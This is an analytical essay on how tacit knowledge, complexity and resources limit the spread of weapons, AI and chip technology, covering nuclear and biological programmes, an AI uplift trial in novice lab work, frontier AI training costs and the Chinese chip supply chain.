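Tacit knowledge can disappear when the people who hold it retire or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons "in an important (though qualified) sense". The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to relearn the craft by trial and error. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. Relearning would also give intelligence agencies time to notice. In their newspaper article, they note that American intelligence monitored even South Africa's relatively small secret programme in reasonable detail.

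The three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 gave some indication of how such skill decays. The American laboratories came to rely more on computer programs, and towards the end some senior staff left. One designer recalled that people began to believe their calculations, and that young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". A laboratory might therefore become more confident as it loses some of its judgement.

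MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to expect too much from uninvention. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible. The nuclear power industry and other civilian and military work would preserve some of the relevant skills. A group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill than the states that planned whole arsenals. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude bomb with readily available tools. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that a terrorist group would need specialists in several fields, some of them with practical experience. Nobody is known to have tried, so neither view has been tested.

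The programmes in the table also suggest that uninvention would not make disarmament permanent. The Soviet Union, France and China each tested a bomb within about nine years, without anyone who had designed one before and with far poorer computers than a government can buy today. If the world disarmed and lost its designers, a determined state could probably do the same. Uninvention would still provide some years of warning, which could be valuable. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex. Other parts include its materials, its institutions and the meanings that people attach to the weapons.

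### Where copiers find the skill

Dennis reaches a similar conclusion about new nuclear programmes. He calls missing skill a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme that lacks hands-on skill will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time for diplomacy or economic pressure. He therefore wants them to disrupt the programme's learning as well as its supply of materials.

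When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their expertise to hostile states, so it paid for projects that gave them peaceful work. Carrigan reports that the feared exodus never happened, even though the projects made slow progress. In her account, successful nuclear states have almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom trained in foreign laboratories early in the programme and then came home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

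Iran may be an exception, since Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report as evidence that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist. But if Carrigan's pattern is typical, governments that watch only for departing weapons experts will miss most of the transfer of skills. They would also have to watch arriving students and engineers, most of whom are learning skills with ordinary civilian uses. Such training is much harder to restrict than a shipment of centrifuge parts.

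### Biological weapons and the cost of secrecy

Biological weapons need no material as scarce as plutonium, so their history shows more clearly what skill and organisation contribute. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) studied the American and Soviet programmes using archives and interviews with scientists who had worked in them. She concludes that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and rarely produce the expected results, however much a government invests.

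Her explanation is mainly about organisation. In a 2012 article with the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme with the necessary information and experts can still fail if its managers organise the work badly or its specialists cannot learn from one another. In her book she describes the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". She finds the same obstacles in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons before releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

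Secrecy makes these problems worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the steps a programme takes to avoid detection make it harder to produce knowledge. Tacit knowledge spreads when people work together and talk freely, but a secret programme has reason to limit who meets whom. A treaty or inspection system that drives a programme into hiding may therefore slow it down even if inspectors never find it.

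Her account resembles Hymans's explanation of failed nuclear projects, and both rely on few cases. Her main cases date from the twentieth century, when laboratories had fewer standard tools. These cases are better evidence that organisation mattered then than that it will always be a barrier.

### Why combat aircraft became harder to copy

International relations scholars have generally assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", meaning they can catch up quickly by using the leaders' research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this no longer holds for the most advanced weapons. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build jet fighters that could rival American ones. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an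 exponential increase in complexity, which has made imitation so hard that it no longer saves time or money.

Complexity matters because a small fault in any of many parts can ruin the whole. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 per cent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. They say China lagged in engines, aerospace software and stealth, and that such problems had also affected an older fighter, the J-15. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, they consider software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program of five million lines would contain 29,500 defects, and a copier would have to find the dangerous ones by testing.

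A small difference in skill can become a large difference in results when a machine has many parts. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 parts that fail independently, and all of them must work. If each of the original maker's parts works 99.99 per cent of the time, the aircraft works about 90 per cent of the time. If each of a copier's parts works 99.9 per cent of the time, its aircraft works only about 37 per cent of the time. With ten parts instead of 1,000, both makers' machines would work at least 99 per cent of the time. Real aircraft have backup systems, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why stolen drawings might be enough to copy a simple machine but not a complex one.

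Gilli and Gilli's historical comparison is less convincing than their account of the mechanism. Germany was already a leading industrial power before 1914, whereas China began its rise far behind the United States. The copier's industrial strength, rather than the weapon's complexity, may therefore explain some of the difference between the two cases.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) makes a different objection. It accepts the argument for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but points out that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master. A state that cannot copy a rival's best fighter may not need to if it can threaten the rival's airfields with simpler missiles. The skill barrier would then prevent the fighter from being copied without preserving the military advantage it was meant to provide.

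### When equipment replaces skill

Skill barriers can also fall, as they did for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a stretch of DNA many times over. Dennis says that in the early days each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers then standardised the method and built it into machines. Today's users need some training on their laboratory's machine, but they do not need to have learned from the inventor, Kary Mullis, or his students. Particle accelerators have followed a similar path, and factories can now buy one for industrial use.

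In such cases, much of the skill has moved to the manufacturer. This makes the technology available to many more people. It can also give governments a point of control, because they can license the sale of a machine more easily than they can restrict what people learn.

Iraq needed skilled people even though it could buy advanced equipment. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it had one of the best-supplied nuclear programmes of any aspiring nuclear state, with foreign machine tools, scientific instruments and computer programs. To explain why it still had no bomb, MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an Israeli air raid that destroyed a reactor in 1981 and a shortage of skilled personnel, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design. Iraqi staff had to learn to use the foreign technology and develop whatever the country could not buy.

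Manufacturers are most likely to standardise a step that many customers need. Thousands of laboratories want to copy DNA, so a company can recover the cost of making PCR easy. Far fewer customers want to combine dozens of steps into an unusual product, so that work requires experience for longer. This is why chip factories still depend on experienced engineers, even though they are full of purchased machines.

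### Can AI replace experience?

AI models might lower skill barriers more broadly than a machine that performs one task. A beginner can describe a problem, upload a photograph and ask what went wrong. Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner can follow a model's advice successfully in the laboratory.

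*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus of a kind common in gene therapy research. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no written procedures, and they had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers who judged the results did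 not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Very few people in either group did.

| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: rate predicted by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
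| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main outcome is far too small to distinguish from chance. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The difference in growing cells was close to statistical significance across all participants and reached it among those who attended nearly every session.

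The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Most likely, the models helped people to get started and to progress further, but did not often help them finish.

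Bad advice was part of the problem. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. Some participants also made little use of the models' capabilities, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

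The trial also suggests that experts can overestimate a skill barrier. More than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with only the internet for guidance, though the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor.

Participants who succeeded at these tasks were still far from completing a whole project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the steps together. They also did not study teams, so the trial cannot show whether AI would help with the management and secrecy problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. People who already have some training might benefit more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

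The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology, which make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, and to software that could connect a model to automated laboratory equipment. They warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Better advice would address the errors that held participants back in assembling DNA, and automated equipment could remove some of the manual work, as the PCR machine did.

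## What does it take to develop a frontier AI system, and who can afford it?

The AI models in that trial came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the handful of companies that can afford to develop frontier AI systems. One frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer must also pay for earlier experiments, researchers, and the chips that serve its customers. Together, these cost several times as much as the training run. Compute is the largest expense. It may also limit how quickly a developer finds better methods, though the evidence is mixed.

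### The price of a training run

The price of a run depends on the amount of computation, the speed of the chips and the rent for using them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed reached in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

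Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run needs about 347 million chip-hours, which cost $694 million at $2 per chip-hour. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 145,000 chips.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent. Their utilisation range is low partly because they study companies using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With those ranges, the same run would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

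### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a far lower figure for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company used a cluster of 2,048 chips and finished the main training stage in less than two months.

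The figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of that size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. The $694 million example involves about 170 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. Efficient methods also helped DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better.

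But the $5.576 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report says that the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested the model's design and data. Similarly, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, puts the cost of training time at $2.75 million but says that this mostly reflects applying the developers' best recipe, and that research on new ideas could have taken much longer.

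Disclosures by two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show how large the remaining costs can be. Denain and Wu compared what these companies and OpenAI each spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
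| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the R&D compute behind a $5.576 million run would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. At OpenAI's ratio, the programme behind the $694 million run would cost about $7 billion.

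These multiples are uncertain. An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. That estimate covered the development of a single model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including research that may benefit later models. The lower multiple is more relevant to a developer that wants one model, and the higher one to a company that wants to stay at the frontier.

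### Who can afford a smaller model

Many more organisations can train a model below the frontier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours developers have reported. Pricing every chip-hour at $2 allows a rough cost comparison, although some of the chips differ.

| Project | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 347 million | $694 million |
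| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 30.84 million | $62 million |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss public institutions) | about 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B (adapted from a Meta model) | 76,160 | $152,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B (adapted from a Google model) | 1,350 | $2,700 |

The last two projects adapted existing open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages, so another company had already paid for most of the training. A government or university that only needs a useful model can therefore spend thousands of times less than a frontier developer. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also falls over time, but frontier models keep getting more capable, and the cost of developing one has been rising.

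### How the cost of the frontier rose

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Between 2016 and 2023, this cost grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, counting only the value that the chips lost during training, since the owner can use them again. Buying all the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The smaller figure applies to a company that already has a cluster and will keep using it. A newcomer must either raise the larger sum or find a cloud company willing to rent it that many chips at once.

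Cottier and colleagues also broke down the total development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. They estimated that hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent, research and engineering staff for 29 to 49 per cent, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

Spending has since risen sharply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's research collection *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It also estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in terms of the number of H100 chips that would provide the same processing power.

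| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The example run would occupy about 8 per cent of OpenAI's chips for 100 days. A company with MiniMax's R&D compute budget of $141 million would have to spend all of it on the run for about five years. The estimates leave out Chinese companies, and a developer with less compute may still produce a strong model, so there may be more than five frontier developers. But a developer would need access to about 600,000 of these chips to match the computing power of the fifth company on the list.

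A developer doesn't have to own its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which means much of the capital comes from those companies' shareholders and lenders. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), the news site Axios put the largest cloud companies' expected 2026 capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion. By renting, a small developer with enough investors can reach the frontier, but it then depends on suppliers that may also be its competitors.

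### Money and electricity

Even the largest companies face limits on what they can spend. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep building at that rate, they would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. However, in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

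The total supply of chips is a more distant limit. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI points out that if their share becomes much larger, their growth will depend more directly on growth in total production. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

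Electricity costs little compared with chips, but it is harder to obtain quickly. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. A one-gigawatt data centre requires $38 billion in capital and costs $0.9 billion a year to operate. It cannot open without a large enough grid connection or its own power station, and both require equipment, construction and permits. Access to electricity could therefore become the main constraint on a company that can easily afford it.

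Local opposition can also stop a project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), citing *The Economist*, reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That is small beside nearly $700 billion of spending in a single year, and some of the projects may have moved elsewhere. OpenAI's threefold annual growth in power suggests that limits on electricity had not stopped the best-funded developer by the end of 2025, though they may have slowed it.

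### The people who know how to do it

Surprisingly few people develop frontier models. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. Many contributors worked on a model only part of the time. Cottier and colleagues' median assumption is that each contributor gave it a fifth of a full-time job, which means GPT-4 took the equivalent of about 57 full-time researchers, engineers and managers. Google listed 941 contributors to its Gemini models, but Cottier and colleagues assumed that nearly half of them did very little of the work.

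Cottier and colleagues estimate that one such employee typically costs $330,000 a year, including shares, taxes and benefits, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. These estimates date from 2024 and combine pay data for Google software engineers with overall figures for AI researchers, engineers and managers, so they are a poor guide to what the most sought-after researchers earn today. Frontier companies can afford to pay more. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI.

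AI developers spend less on staff than on compute. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. Epoch AI based these figures partly on press reports of Anthropic's projections. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts, which show that MiniMax spent 15 per cent of its total on staff and Z.ai spent 23 per cent.

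Total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so recruits in general do not seem scarce. People who have already run a very large training project are probably harder to find. Their skill, like that of weapons designers, comes from practice. Few employers have enough chips to offer that practice, so a shortage of compute can also cause a shortage of skilled people.

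When experienced staff leave, they take some of this knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the end of 2025 it was probably using more compute than any developer except OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

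Denain and Wu note that knowledge also spreads through publications, rumours and the study of how a rival's model behaves. A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. If followers can learn what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share of 12.3 per cent is close to OpenAI's.

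Epoch AI doubts that ideas borrowed from the leader can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Borrowing is therefore more useful for staying a fixed distance behind the leader than for overtaking it.

### Do new ideas need much compute?

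A developer short of compute might try to compensate by inventing more efficient methods, but whether this works depends on how much compute the research itself takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

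Some of the most important ideas needed very little compute. The experiments for the Transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But some required a large cluster for a short time, because they were meant to make thousands of chips work together.

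Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically. He favours trading some speed in AI progress for safety, so he would have preferred a different result.

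Requirements rose steeply over time, however. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Seven of the eight innovations in the catalogue from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 1,000 times as much as the Transformer. A cap that allowed half of the older innovations would have blocked most of the recent ones.

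Even these seven recent experiments were cheap compared with a frontier run. Each would have cost between about $90,000 and $535,000 at the rates in the earlier example. Barnett expects that if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips. That much compute would cost $1.4 million at the same rates, which many companies and some universities could afford.

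Such low costs seem hard to reconcile with the billions that OpenAI spends on R&D compute, partly because Barnett counted only what successful publications reported. He left out failed attempts, most of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a much larger model, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret. He also excluded post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

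The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a small team can invent a valuable method, but weaker evidence that such a team can work out which of many methods to use in a frontier model. Choosing among methods may use most of the experimental compute.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between compute and research labour is above 1, more or better researchers can largely make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

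Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the amount of compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

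Their first estimate of the elasticity, σ, was 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour are good substitutes. If labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, a firm would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that researchers can hardly replace compute. The two estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The first counts operations, which became much cheaper while firms bought many more of them per employee, as one would expect if compute and researchers were good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a firm can afford. These experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than the price of an operation fell.

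Suppose a company doubles its staff, uses 100 times as much research compute, and makes its largest model 100 times bigger. Each employee then has 50 times as much compute, but the company can run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before, or half as many per employee. Which of these two measures is right depends on whether researchers can trust small experiments to predict what happens in large models.

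The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would not change if the true fraction were different but constant, but they could if it varied over time. The second estimate is especially fragile because the assumption implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run never changed. Both economists also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

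### When AI does some of the research

The answer matters more if AI systems can do research themselves, since a developer could then increase its research labour very quickly. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 would stop this increase from causing runaway progress, because the supply of compute would limit what any number of AI researchers could achieve. The exception, which they consider fairly implausible, is if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could have produced runaway progress even without AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model, but does not address when a shortage of experimental compute would prevent runaway progress.

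Cunningham and colleagues approach the question by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Progress would accelerate without any additional people or chips if the following product were greater than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

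They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term they use about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests. The second term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

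Models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point, the best available figure. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become roughly nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on this evidence AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

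Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough, and its inputs are changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This growth could mean that each gain in capability now helps research more than the two-year average suggests. But it also means research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower the first term and raise the 15 per cent threshold.

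A developer that relies on AI systems to do research can replace some of its hiring with more compute, because those systems run on chips. This would help a developer that has plenty of chips but too few experienced staff. It would help much less if the developer had enough staff but too few chips, because the AI systems and their experiments would compete for the same chips.

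## Why can so few firms make advanced chips, and how fast can a rival catch up?

Even a well-funded AI developer depends on the few companies that can make advanced AI chips. Those companies depend on specialised suppliers, including a single Dutch firm that builds the machines for printing the finest circuits. China is trying to build its own version of the whole supply chain, with heavy state support. In 2026 its best AI chips were three to four years behind the American ones, and it made far fewer of them. The gap will probably last until at least 2030, but forecasts of when it will close differ by many years.

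### From design to finished chip

An AI chip combines one or more processors with fast memory in a single package. Making one involves five main stages.

| Stage | Leading firms | Main Chinese firms | Why entry is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei | Developers rely on Nvidia's mature software |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Aishengna | The most advanced machine has over 100,000 components |
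| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | Many chips are defective until a factory gains experience |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT | Makers must stack and connect thin layers of memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | One fault can ruin a package full of expensive parts |

Several Chinese companies design AI chips, so design is probably the easiest stage to enter. Persuading developers to use a new chip is harder. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, describes how frontier AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose weaknesses in its CUDA software, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

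Lithography uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The best of them, called immersion machines, place a thin layer of water above the wafer to focus the light more finely. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer features. ASML had 98.7 per cent of the immersion market in 2024 and is the only company that has developed a commercial EUV machine. An immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, and ASML's most advanced EUV systems cost more than $200 million each, according to TrendForce (2026).

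Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. They can reach 7 nm without EUV by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, a technique called multipatterning. This is slower, costs more and causes more defects.

### The long development of EUV

ASML had working EUV machines more than a decade before chipmakers could use them in production. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* dates commercial development from 1997, when an industry consortium formed to build on research from the 1980s. ASML joined in 1999, shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008 and had a full prototype in 2010. Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with EUV in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020, 23 years after the consortium formed.

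The light source was one of the hardest parts. In ASML's machines, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into plasma, which gives off EUV light. ASML had first tried xenon. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that ASML's sources delivered about 10 watts in early demonstration machines in 2007, still only up to 11 watts during wafer exposure in prototypes in 2012, and 250 watts in the versions introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019.

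Each exposure needs a certain amount of light, so other things being equal, a 10-watt source would take 25 times as long per exposure as a 250-watt one. A machine with a weak source might therefore print good chips but too slowly to be useful to a factory. A production machine also has to protect its mirrors from tin debris, run reliably for long periods, and line up each layer of the circuit precisely with the one below.

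ASML could not have developed EUV machines alone. It relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and some of the most important, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, were world leaders before work on EUV began. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the project going through years without commercial sales. TSMC's engineers also helped refine the machines, and TSMC's director in charge of EUV described the two companies as "one team".

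ASML has since tied its main suppliers to itself. In 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes the light sources. It also owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and that subsidiary works exclusively with ASML. A rival therefore has to replace much of the supplier network as well as ASML's own work.

### Why factory skill determines yield

A company that buys the best lithography machines still has to learn how to make chips with them. Yield is the share of finished chips that work. Chipmakers cut many chips, or dies, from each wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, then:

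Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, the factory has about one fatal defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. From that defect rate, the formula gives the yield for larger chips and for a factory that halves its defects.

| Die | Area | Yield | Yield with half the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 84% |
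| Each of two dies in the Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 mm² | 35% | 59% |
| Each of two dies in the Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 mm² | 18% | 42% |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 35% |

The 70 per cent is an assumption, and real yields also depend on the design, so these figures illustrate only the general pattern. Halving the defects raises the output of phone chips by a fifth but nearly triples the output of the largest dies. Factory skill therefore matters much more to a maker of AI chips than to a maker of phone chips. TechInsights reaches a similar conclusion about SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). SMIC's newest process works well for a Huawei phone processor, but TechInsights expects low yields for data-centre chips.

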